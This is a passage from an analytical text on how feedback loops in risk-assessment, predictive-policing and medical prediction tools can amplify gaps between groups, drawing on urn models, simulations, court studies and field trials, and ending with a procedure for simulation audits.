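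Calling the bias a constant one point is also misleading, because the total weight on new evidence in the urn falls as the record grows. At the first update, that weight is one-third, and the bias makes up 3 percent of it. The bias makes up about half of the weight by the fiftieth assessment and all of it by the ninety-ninth, leaving none for the label.

Beyond that point the formula stops working, because the weight on the label turns negative and a high-risk label would lower a person's risk. A Black defendant with a chance of 99.9 percent at the two-hundredth assessment would have a chance of 100.4 percent after a low-risk label. Laufer's condition that ρ may not exceed 1 − γ rules this out, but 1 − γ keeps falling towards zero, so any fixed positive ρ eventually exceeds it. Laufer's further claim, that any positive ρ eventually drives the chance to 1 for Black defendants and to 0 for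 white defendants, therefore does not follow from the formula as written.

The claim holds if the bias is reduced whenever it would break the condition, and the two groups then separate completely. From the ninety-ninth assessment onwards, however, the labels have no effect, so the model is no longer a model of feedback. The growth to about 63 points occurs with or without this change, because almost all of it happens while the weights are still valid.

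### Where the bias enters

A more natural place for a biased tool to do its damage is the label. Take the simplest urn again, with one ball of each colour and k at 1. Whenever a Black defendant comes up for assessment, add one percentage point to the chance of a high-risk label, and let the label affect the record in the usual way. The extra point now reaches the person's future risk only through the label, and with only the label's weight. The first assessment adds a third of a point to the gap in risk, the next a quarter and the one after that a fifth. After 100 assessments the total is

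1 point × (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/102) = 3.7 points

The gap in labels is always one point larger than the gap in risk, because the tool adds one point to the existing gap. The label gap rises from 1 point at the first assessment to 4.7 points at the 101st.

| How the two groups differ | Gap in risk after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point apart at the start, no bias afterwards | 1.0 points | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
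| One point added to the chance of each high-risk label | 0.3 points | 1.6 points | 3.7 points |
| One point added to risk itself at each update | 1.0 points | 9.6 points | 63 points |

An auditor at launch could describe the bias in all three rows as one percentage point. Making the loop stronger does not bring the second row close to the third. With k at 0.1, the gap after 100 rounds is 1.8 points, and with k at 10 it is still below 5.

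The second row is closer to how the PSA and the Indiana tool work. Both calculate a new total from the person's record each time, without adding it to the previous one. If age at first arrest is worth two points, it is worth two points at every assessment, so an unfair item of that kind tilts every label by a similar amount. The third row would fit a tool that used its own last score as an input and then counted the unfair item again, or a system in which every assessment does some extra harm to one group, whatever the label. Such systems may exist, but the static facts that Laufer gives as the source of the bias do not produce one by themselves.

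Both versions also leave out changes that would limit the gap. People age, old offences drop out of some scores, and a parolee may find a steady job for reasons unrelated to the tool. If such changes erased a tenth of the gap each round, even a tool that added a full point to risk each time could never push the gap past ten points, because at ten points the loss in each round would equal the gain.

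Meldgin and colleagues also found that bias accumulated less in their simulated companies when more people left, and parole has high turnover. In Illinois, where supervision after lesser offences now lasts six months, a parolee who is reassessed annually might leave before a second assessment. People who repeatedly return to prison or parole could still be assessed many times, so those most exposed to a feedback loop may be a small group.

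In all these versions, the tool adds no more bias when the gap is wide than when it is narrow. In the National Research Council's example of the teachers, by contrast, a pupil's poor marks make the next teacher's judgement more biased. A loop gain above one requires a mechanism like this, and the existing gap has to produce more new bias than the loop loses in the same round. Laufer's urn has no such mechanism, with or without the extra point.

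## Why the same first measurement can precede different futures

Whether a gap settles or runs away depends on two quantities, and an audit at launch measures only one of them. Let d(t) be the gap between two groups after round t, in percentage points. Suppose that each round multiplies the existing gap by the loop gain g and adds a fresh bias b:

d(t+1) = g·d(t) + b

If the groups start level and a new tool adds one point to the gap between them each round, the gap after the first round is one point whatever the gain, because there was no earlier gap to multiply. The gain affects the size of the gap only from the second round on.

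| Loop gain | Gap after 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 points | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 8.8 | settles at 10 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | grows by a point a round |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | grows ever faster until something limits it |

When the gain is below one, the gap settles at b/(1 − g), where each round removes as much as it adds. A gain of 0.9 gives the ten-point ceiling from the previous section. So a gap can grow tenfold even though only 90% of it carries over from each round to the next.

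A larger sample would measure the first column more precisely, but all four rows have the same number there. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind could determine it. One audit can identify b here, but not g.

Knowing the gain roughly does not help much either when the gain is close to one. An auditor who knew that it was between 0.85 and 0.95 could conclude only that the gap would settle between 7 and 20 points.

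Measuring over several rounds can in principle reveal the gain. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that two consecutive retraining steps are enough to recover the strength of a loop of this form, by comparing the second change with the first. The proof assumes exact measurements and a loop that stays the same, and Hardt shows that the comparison no longer isolates the feedback if conditions drift between rounds. Sampling error also makes early detection difficult. By the sample-size formula used earlier for audits, telling a second-round gap of 1.9 points from one of 2.1 takes about 980,000 people per group. By the tenth round, when the gaps are 6.5 and 15.9 points, about 440 people per group would be enough, but the tool would already have treated people unequally for ten rounds.

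### Where the linear rule breaks down

The rule is a simplification. With a gain of 1.1, it predicts an impossible gap of more than 100 points after 26 rounds, so the growth must slow at some point. It also describes only averages and leaves out chance.

Its boldest assumption is that one gain applies to gaps of every size. In *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, Baek and Makhdoumi model a firm that judges applicants from a noisy signal of their skill. The noise is smaller for groups from which the firm hired many people in the previous round. They prove that the firm's hiring rate for a group settles at a positive level if the noise starts below a threshold, and falls to zero if the noise starts above it.

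Two groups of equal size and skill can therefore start almost level but on opposite sides of the threshold, and the firm ends up hiring steadily from one and never from the other. If both start on the same side, they end up level, even if they started further apart. No single value of g produces both results. An auditor of such a firm would need to know the threshold, which is stricter for smaller groups, as well as the gap between the groups.

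### Drug patrols in Oakland

The best-known worked example of a runaway feedback loop comes from predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and police patrol there. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor, on drug crimes in Oakland, California. The algorithm is based on models of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in the same place.

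Lum and Isaac estimated drug use without police data by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same for both groups.

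That result involves no feedback, since the simulated patrols left the records unchanged. An auditor with the same health survey could have found the disparity before launch. Lum and Isaac added feedback in a second run. They assumed that police would record 20 percent more crimes in any square the software targeted, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. Under that assumption, the gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted squares and elsewhere grew wider than in the first run. Predictions became more concentrated, but Lum and Isaac did not report whether the racial gap also grew.

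According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug crime was the case for which independent survey data existed. Lum added that the second run does not depend on the estimates of drug use. Even if the crime data were representative at first, they would become unrepresentative once police found more crime wherever the software sent them. This is a good defence of the mechanism, but it does not show how strong the effect is. Victims usually report burglaries and car thefts themselves, so patrols may add much less to those records than to drug-crime records.

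### One officer and two areas

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Nobody records crime in the other area that day. The model assumes, in the software's favour, that officers find crime at each area's true rate. The aim is to patrol each area in proportion to its share of the crime.

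If both areas have the same crime rate, this is the Pólya urn from the previous section, except that nothing changes on days when the officer finds no crime. The share of patrols therefore settles at a random level. Starting with one record per area, it could end up anywhere, but with 100 records each it usually ends up within seven percentage points of half. The average share stays at its starting value, so if past policing left 60 records in one area and 40 in the other, the first area's final share averages 60 percent. An officer who chose areas by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the crime rates are equal.

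Two cities with the same crime, records and software can end up with different patrols by chance alone, so no audit at launch could predict which patrols each city would get.

Unequal rates remove the luck from the final result. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to area A and 11 percent of visits to area B, and let x be B's share of the records. The chance that the next record comes from B is

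0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

At x = 50 percent this is 52.4 percent, and at x = 90 percent it is 90.8 percent. It is greater than x for every x between 0 and 100 percent, so the records keep drifting towards B. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem by Henrik Renlund to prove that B's share tends to 100 percent with certainty, although B has only 52.4 percent of the crime. If the share starts at 50 percent, it passes through 52.4 percent on the way, and an audit on that day would find the patrols allocated exactly in proportion to crime.

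Ensign and colleagues then used the Oakland data from Lum and Isaac. The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, and the area with the second most had 379. These counts became the starting numbers of balls. The estimated true rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. After each round, every ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing, because PredPol gives old crimes less weight and eventually drops them. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 days, the first area's share of patrols tended to 100 percent.

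### How long a runaway takes

A proof about the limit does not establish how quickly the process approaches it. In the urn with rates of 10 and 11 percent, the odds that the next record comes from B are always 1.1 times B's current odds. B's records therefore grow in proportion to A's records raised to the power 1.1, by a theorem in Pemantle (2007), *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*.

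If the two areas start with equal records, B gets 90 percent of the patrols once it has nine times as many records as A. Before that happens, A's records must grow by a factor r for which r^0.1 = 9, so r is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. Even a 60 percent share requires A's records to grow 58-fold. These figures describe the typical path from a long starting record. If the starting record is short, early luck can skew it much sooner. But for areas with such similar crime rates, the proved limit is too far off to matter to a police department.

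Forgetting greatly speeds up the feedback loop because it removes old records that would otherwise outweigh new ones. By the same reasoning, the first area's share in the Oakland pair would typically pass 90 percent after about 800 days with 1 percent forgetting, but only after more than 700 years without it. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without forgetting, which is right for the eventual limit, but the typical share without forgetting would be only about 70 percent after 1,000 days. A department that discards old data to keep its forecasts current may therefore be strengthening the loop.

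Residents' reports have the opposite effect, since they come in from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Let w be the weight on reports and 1 − w the weight on crimes that officers discover, and let each area's residents report crime at its true rate, λ_A or λ_B. The patrols settle where B's share of new records equals its share of old ones:

x = λ_B[x + w(1 − x)] / (λ_B[x + w(1 − x)] + λ_A[(1 − x) + wx])

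Solving this for several weights gives the share of patrols that the area with more crime ends up with.

| Weight on residents' reports | Areas with rates of 10 and 11 percent | The two Oakland areas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 1 percent | 91 percent | 97 percent |
| 10 percent | 62 percent | 78 percent |
| 50 percent | 54 percent | 60 percent |
| Reports only (the correct share) | 52 percent | 57 percent |

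Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports cannot remove the distortion entirely, but at equal weights the remaining error is small, at one point in the first case and three in the second. The extreme result requires a system that gets almost all its data from its own patrols, which may be close to what happens in drug enforcement.

The table depends on residents reporting crime at the true rate, which Ensign and colleagues themselves doubt. If people in one area trust the police less and call less often, their reports will move the patrols towards the wrong share.

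Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, retraining it daily on the last 180 days of incidents. Over 300 one-year simulations, the allocation varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct share. The software seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reports. When they discounted discoveries from the more heavily patrolled area, the results fluctuated around the correct share.

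### A gap that shrinks first

The feedback loop behaves less regularly when crime patterns change, as they do in reality. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replaced constant crime rates with Baltimore's actual crime records. Over 300 simulated days, they compared PredPol with two versions of traditional hot-spot mapping, one using a month of past crimes and the other at least a year. They repeated the comparison in eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

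On the first day, PredPol's patrols detected the largest share of crimes in four of the eight settings. On the last day, the long-memory map's patrols detected the largest share in six. Averaged over the whole period, PredPol had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five settings. But inequality between neighbourhoods grew under PredPol in all eight settings and under the long-memory map in three. The long-memory map's slower change is consistent with its forgetting old data more slowly.

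In some settings the racial gap narrowed. Semsar and colleagues noticed that in all of them the loop was pushing patrols towards the group that had received fewer at the start, so the gap might later reverse. The linear rule can produce the same pattern. For example, with an initial gap of five points against one group, a gain of 0.9 and a bias of one point per round against the other group, the gap falls to about two points after two rounds. An auditor who returned then would report good progress, but the gap crosses zero during the fourth round and eventually settles at ten points against the other group.

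The direction of the bias was not predictable from earlier work either. When the data included all types of crime, patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, but when it included only aggravated assaults, PredPol shifted them towards Black neighbourhoods. The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crime that occurred and assumes patrols deter nobody, so it is better evidence of how the algorithms behave than of what would happen in Baltimore.

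### When retraining settles

A single gap cannot describe most models, because they have many parameters. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked when repeated retraining converges if each model changes the data used to train the next. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

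Their simplest example follows the linear rule. Suppose 60 percent of one type of person and 40 percent of another would default on a loan if no model were in use. Predictions are partly self-fulfilling, so each point by which a prediction differs from 50 percent moves the true rate 0.3 points in the same direction. The first model correctly learns 60 and 40. Its use changes the true rates to 63 and 37, the next model learns those, and with repeated retraining the rates settle at about 64 and 36. The gap grows from 20 points to 20/(1 − 0.3), or about 28.6.

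For models in general, Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition that depends on three quantities. Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. Smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have, so a high γ means the error rises steeply on either side of the best model.

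If two models' parameters differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the best model moves by at most εβ/γ. So each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by no more than εβ/γ. If feedback is weak enough that this number is below one, every starting model converges to the same stable point, and each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance.

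A developer can calculate or bound β and γ from the loss function and the range of the data. But ε describes how people and institutions react to the model, and a fixed set of old cases may contain no information about that. The auditor of the linear loop faced the same obstacle with g.

Retraining can also converge when the condition is not met, although Perdomo and colleagues show that it can fail to converge if any one part of the condition is missing. They simulated a lender with records on 18,357 people, in which applicants adjusted three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change and diverged when they were easy to change. In a variant with one small training step per round, none of the settings met the corresponding condition, yet those in which applicants responded less to the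 model still converged.

A different limitation matters more for parole. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the basic theory ignores history and treats the world as responding to each model as if it were the first. But a parolee's record carries over from one model to the next. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses an extension in which the new data also depend on the old. The extension's guarantee of convergence requires the stricter condition ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

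Hardt makes a serious argument that regularisation can make retraining settle even when a model's influence is strong. Regularisation penalises large predictions, and developers normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise. A penalty of size δ divides both g and b by 1 + δ. With a gain of 1.1 and a penalty of 0.2, the effective gain is 0.92, and a predicted gap that would have grown without limit settles at ten points. Under suitable conditions, retraining then ranks cases by what Hardt calls the stable signal, the part of the outcome that the model does not influence. On a video platform, that might be the quality of the videos. In arrest records, however, that part includes older habits of enforcement, and retraining would settle on those too.

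### Stable and unfair

Stability means only that the model fits the data it generates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model. A different model might still make fewer errors on the data it would generate. An auditor who tests a stable model on current data will find that retraining cannot improve it, and could easily mistake this for evidence that the model has no problems.

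Jin and colleagues give an example in which a model starts out perfectly accurate and becomes unfair as people respond to it and it is retrained. People's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those at 0.5 or above are qualified. A threshold of 0.5 therefore classifies everyone correctly, and an audit of the entire population before launch would find no errors. Then people raise their scores without becoming better qualified. Members of the larger group, 70 percent of the population, can raise theirs by 0.2 times the threshold, but members of the smaller group by only 0.01 times. Retraining raises the threshold to keep out unqualified members of the larger group, until it settles at 0.625. At that threshold, the model correctly classifies everyone in the larger group and about 88 percent of the smaller one. All of its errors are rejections of qualified people, and they affect nearly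 a quarter of the qualified members of the smaller group.

The paper's other example is a sampling loop. Two groups make up 70 and 30 percent of users and need different predictions, but the model makes one prediction for everyone, closer to what suits the majority. After one round the split is 74 to 26, and the shift continues until the smaller group has gone. The model is then stable and makes no errors on the users left to audit, because they all belong to the group it suits.

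## Evidence from courts, policing and other live systems

Simulations can show how a feedback loop would behave if people responded as assumed. To learn how people actually respond, researchers have to follow real decisions and estimate how much each one changes the next. Most of this evidence comes from courts, and most of it concerns human judges.

### Sentences that lead to more sentences

In the longer draft, Laufer looked for feedback in 12,066 court docket summaries from Philadelphia in 2011. Laufer tested whether defendants with longer sentences went on to accumulate more prison time than others with the same recorded risk factors and charges, counting until two years after the minimum sentence. The controls were criminal history, demographics, the severity of the charges and PSA scores calculated from the dockets. Philadelphia's judges did not sentence by algorithm, so this tests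 for feedback between human decisions.

In the main regression, which covered 6,215 cases, each extra day of sentence was associated with 0.129 more days in later sentences (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.18). Laufer repeated the analysis on 1,473 people whose only conviction was for the same drug-dealing offence, and the figure was 0.094 days.

The main regression had an R² of 0.008, so its variables together accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in later sentences. A real effect can coexist with a low R², but controls that predict so little probably missed some of what judges knew about defendants' prospects. Laufer acknowledges that judges may see details missing from the dockets, and that juvenile records were unavailable. If judges give longer sentences to people they recognize as likely to return, the correlation would appear even if the sentences had no effect.

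Taken at face value, 0.129 means the loop fades quickly. An extra year in the first sentence would add 47 days to later ones, those 47 days would add six more, and those six would add less than one. Laufer concludes that path dependence plays an important role in sentencing, but for the loop gain to reach one, about seven-eighths of the effect would have to fall outside the two-year window. With controls, the regression also showed no detectable difference in later sentences between Black defendants and others. It did not test whether an extra day affects one group more than the other.

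### Randomly assigned judges

Many courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges are much harsher than others. Defendants who draw a harsh judge are otherwise similar to those who draw a lenient one, so differences in their later outcomes reflect the sentence and not hidden facts about the defendant. *Short- and long-term effects of imprisonment on future felony convictions* (Harding, Morenoff and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to 111,110 people sentenced for felonies in Michigan between 2003 and 2006. The table gives the effect of a prison sentence, compared with probation, on the chance of a later admission to prison.

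| Group and starting point | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonwhite, from release | +8.0 points | +17.6 | +19.5 |
| White, from release | +9.9 | +18.8 | +19.7 |
| Nonwhite, from sentencing | −1.5 | +2.1 | +9.8 |
| White, from sentencing | −0.6 | +6.8 | +14.0 |

(Laufer's draft reports the three-year effect as 18 to 19 percent. Harding and colleagues measured percentage points, which makes it a much larger effect.)

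An evaluator who checked one year after sentencing would have concluded that a prison sentence slightly reduced returns to prison or made no difference. About 86 percent of the people sent to prison were still there, so they had little chance of being readmitted. The effect became visible only after most had been released.

Most of the increase came from technical violations. Prison had no detectable effect on the chance of a new felony conviction after release, which fits the supervision studies from Houston and Illinois. Yet after five years, former prisoners were more likely to have gone back to prison with a new sentence, by 4 percentage points for nonwhite people and 9 for white people. Harding and colleagues suspect that judges sentence people more harshly if they have been to prison before. If so, a prison record would feed back into later sentences even if the person's behaviour had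 not changed.

The effects did not differ significantly by race. If a return to prison has the same effect as the first prison sentence, which the study did not test, the loop gain is about 0.2. Under the linear rule in the previous section, feedback of that strength amplifies the gap without runaway growth, making the long-run gap a quarter larger than the gap that sentencing creates each round. Harding and colleagues add that the total harm falls far more heavily on Black Americans, whose imprisonment rate nationwide is over five times that of white Americans.

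These estimates apply to people whom one judge would imprison and another would not. The figures for the five years after release leave out the third of prisoners who were released too late to be followed for that long. Michigan returned fewer parolees to prison than the national average, so the effect may be larger elsewhere.

Similar studies disagree about whether prison changes behaviour. *The Criminal and Labor Market Impacts of Incarceration* (Mueller-Smith, 2015) found that in Harris County, Texas, increased offending after release more than cancelled out the crimes prevented during imprisonment. Each additional year inside also lowered later employment by 3.6 percentage points. *Incarceration, Recidivism and Employment* (Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues, 2016) found that imprisonment in Norway discouraged further crime. *Heterogeneous Impacts of Sentencing Decisions* (Jordan, Karger and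 Neal, 2023), a study of 70,581 felony cases in Chicago, found that prison lastingly reduced new charges among first offenders, but found no reduction among repeat offenders beyond their time inside.

Laufer's own literature review also includes null results. In one study, Camp and Gaes compared 561 California prisoners with the same risk level whom the state had placed in either low-security or higher-security prisons. Both groups were equally likely to be punished for misconduct.

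The same harsh decision can raise a person's later risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the place and the person. If prison reduces reoffending, a group that gets harsher sentences would look less risky at the next assessment, and the loop would narrow the gap in scores. Evidence that imprisonment leads to further imprisonment is stronger than evidence that it leads to further crime, so the strength of a loop depends heavily on whether a risk tool counts imprisonment or crime.

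### A trial of acting on a risk forecast

Philadelphia's probation department has used a machine-learning model since 2009 to forecast who will commit a serious crime, and it supervises people accordingly. *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* (Hyatt and Barnes, 2015) reports a randomised trial of acting on these forecasts. Of 832 men the model had labelled high-risk, 447 received intensive supervision and 385 received much less restrictive supervision.

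After a year, prosecutors had charged 40.5 percent of the intensive group with a new offence and 41.6 percent of the others. The time to first arrest was almost identical in both groups, so closer supervision did not uncover crimes sooner. But the share who absconded was 11.2 percentage points higher in the intensive group, and the share who spent time in the local jails was 12.3 points higher. The intensive group also had more court hearings for violating the rules.

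The trial provides unusually direct evidence about the first half of a feedback loop, because a real algorithm applied the label and random assignment determined whether anyone acted on it. The model's 48 inputs include earlier sentences, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department catalogue of programme evaluations. Time in jail for a violation could therefore raise the next forecast, depending on how the model counts it. But the trial measured arrests, compliance, drug use and custody, not the next forecast. It also excluded anyone with a high-risk forecast in the previous year, who would already have been in a second round. The researchers did not analyse subgroups, although about 72 percent of the men were Black and 21 percent white.

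### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

The main field experiment on predictive policing and race took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Mohler, Short and colleagues designed it to test whether forecasts could reduce crime, and reported it in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015). Officers received a daily map of 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. The map came from either an algorithm or the division's own crime analyst, chosen at random each day, and officers did not know which.

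*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later used the same trial to compare arrests by group. The percentages below are shares of all arrests of Black, Latino and white people in each division.

| Division | Days compared | Black share, analyst days | Black share, algorithm days | Latino share, analyst days | Latino share, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
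| Foothill | 124 | 11.5% | 10.8% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| North Hollywood | 152 | 14.9% | 14.9% | 57.4% | 57.5% |
| Southwest | 234 | 66.4% | 67.3% | 29.7% | 30.0% |

The differences are tiny and not statistically significant. With over 10,000 arrests, a shift of two or three percentage points in the share of arrestees who were Black would probably have been detectable. But only about 6 percent of arrests on algorithm days took place inside the target boxes, so even a large bias there would barely have changed the totals for a whole division.

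Inside the boxes, police made nearly twice as many arrests on algorithm days (326) as on analyst days (169), after adjusting for the number of days. Arrests per reported crime did not rise, because the algorithm had picked places with more crime. The Black share of these arrests was 49 percent on analyst days and 56 percent on algorithm days. That difference was not significant either, but with so few arrests the test could reliably detect only differences of more than about ten percentage points.

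Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and served as directors, as the published version by Brantingham and colleagues discloses, but their conclusion is suitably narrow. The trial compares the algorithm with human analysts, so it cannot establish whether policing was fair on the days guided by either one. It also has no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The trial is even less informative about feedback. Each division took part for between 167 and 239 days, whereas runaway feedback in the Oakland urn model typically took about 800 days, even when old records faded. A longer trial of the same design would not have fixed this, because the algorithm and the analyst worked in the same division with the same crime records. If patrols on an algorithm day added extra crimes to a neighbourhood's record, the analyst could see them the next day. Slow distortion of the records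 would therefore affect both algorithm days and analyst days, and would largely cancel out of the comparison. Detecting it would require a trial lasting several years that compared separate areas, each with its own records.

A strong loop was also unlikely because the algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues concede that pessimism may be justified if police apply the method to arrests or to crimes where officers have more discretion, as in the Oakland simulation.

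The trial also gives a reason to expect weaker feedback than the simulations assumed. With average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 percent under the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent under the analysts', although the trial was too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. If patrols prevent more crimes than they discover, recorded crime in the targeted area falls and later forecasts send officers elsewhere.

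### People and machines in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can measure the steps of a loop directly. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers did so 65 percent of the time.

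New participants then judged 300 arrays, seeing the AI's answer after giving their own. Before seeing any of the AI's answers, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. With the AI, the share of "more sad" among their first answers averaged 56.3 percent and reached 61.4 percent in the last block. People who started with no bias ended with a bias of 11 points, up from the original 3, so by that measure one pass through the loop multiplied the bias by almost four. When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias did not grow.

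Most of the amplification came from training on inconsistent answers. When Glickman and Sharot gave the classifier correct labels but changed 3 percent of them to "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they gave it random labels with the same 3-point tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. A model that can't find a reliable pattern in individual cases can still improve its score by always giving the most common answer. This matters for models trained on real records, because human decisions about borderline cases are often inconsistent.

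People absorbed only part of the AI's bias. In another task, participants estimated what share of a set of dots was moving right, and an algorithm overstated the share by 25 points. Their estimates shifted by about 2 points after 30 rounds, and in a longer follow-up their bias averaged 5 points. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the face classifier on the newly biased answers, so they measured only one pass through the feedback loop and did not test whether a second would amplify the bias again.

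In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) followed a feedback loop for 50 rounds in which people, not AI, made the decisions. They recruited 2,000 people to play hiring managers in networks of ten. Each manager repeatedly hired from ten groups of candidates, identified only by colour, and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. In one condition, all ten groups were equally good.

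Managers who saw only their own results spread their hires fairly widely. When managers also saw one another's results, entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread their hires, was 48.5 percent lower by the end. In over 78 percent of trials, a single group received more than half of the final hires. This is path dependence in real people, and an audit of the candidates or of the managers' initial beliefs would have found no bias. When one group really was better, sharing results raised managers' earnings by 17 percent, so an employer might still want it.

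### Medicine, where harm can look like accuracy

Doctors use prediction models to decide whom to treat, and the treatment then affects whether the prediction comes true. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that such a model can harm patients while its accuracy holds steady or improves. Their evidence is mathematical proof and numerical experiments, not hospital data.

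In one example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy near the end of life. It builds a model of six-month survival and keeps treating only the patients with the longest predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

Suppose 60 percent of slow-tumour patients and 40 percent of fast-tumour patients survived when everyone received treatment, and that survival in the fast-tumour group falls to 25 percent without it. If the groups are equal in size, the model's accuracy, by the measure used earlier for the PSA, rises from 60 percent to 68 percent. An auditor who returned after launch to check accuracy would see an improvement, even though the survival gap had grown from 20 points to 35 in a single round. Retraining the model on the new records would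 make withholding treatment look even more justified.

In *Unveiling Human Bias in Sequential Decision Making*, Cochran, David and Zayas-Cabán (2026) analysed 27,831 visits to an emergency department where a physician sends each arriving patient either to a traditional room or to an area for less serious cases. They found that this choice significantly affected the care of later patients, an effect that a study treating each patient separately would miss. However, the decisions were human, the data were observational, and the study did not measure a gap between groups.

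### What nobody has measured

A direct test of compounding bias would have to follow the gap between real groups over several rounds of an automated tool's use and compare it with the gap where the tool had no influence. None of the field or laboratory studies above does all of this.

| Study | Who or what made the decision | Longest follow-up | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer | Judges | Two years after minimum sentence | Random assignment, later rounds |
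| Harding and colleagues | Judges | Five years after release | An automated tool, later rounds |
| Hyatt and Barnes | Forecasting model and probation officers | One year | The next forecast, group differences |
| Brantingham and colleagues | Algorithm or analyst, then police | 239 days | Separate crime records for each method |
| Glickman and Sharot | Classifier and participants | 300 judgements | Retraining on the new answers |
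| Gao and Bai | Participants | 50 rounds | An automated tool, real social groups |

The court studies come closest to measuring a loop gain, with a figure of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for sentences leading to further sentences. Nobody has published a comparable figure for risk scores leading to higher risk scores, although agencies that reassess people every year must have the records to calculate one.

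Few independent researchers have tested predictive policing software on real data because the companies have not released the data, according to press coverage reposted by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

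## Auditing by repeated simulation

Measuring a feedback loop in the field takes years, and an agency deciding whether to launch a tool can't wait that long. It can instead use a simulation audit, in which the auditor simulates the system many times, with many rounds in each run, and measures how the gap between groups develops. Because no real person reacts to the simulated decisions, the auditor must supply a response model, an assumed rule for how people or data react to the system.

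### The procedure

To test a lender's credit model before launch, an auditor first chooses a population, usually the records of past applicants, and a horizon, which is the number of rounds to simulate. The horizon should extend to the lender's next planned redesign of the model, because a gap between groups that is harmless at round five can become serious by round twenty.

The auditor then writes the response model. It might specify that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by some number of points, that defaulting lowers it by more, and that some share of rejected applicants never apply again. The auditor needs to give a source and a plausible range for every number.

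Before the first run, the auditor should also write down what counts as failure: how large a gap, after how many rounds, and in what share of runs. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the result can change the threshold.

In each round, the lender's model scores the current applicants, the lending rule approves or rejects them, and the response model updates their records. The auditor should use the lender's real model, cutoffs and retraining schedule, since a simplified stand-in may have a different loop gain. Some outcomes are random, such as whether a borrower with an 80 percent chance of repaying actually repays, so one run is only one possible history. The auditor therefore repeats the simulation hundreds or thousands of times with different random draws, then does the same for other values of the uncertain parameters.

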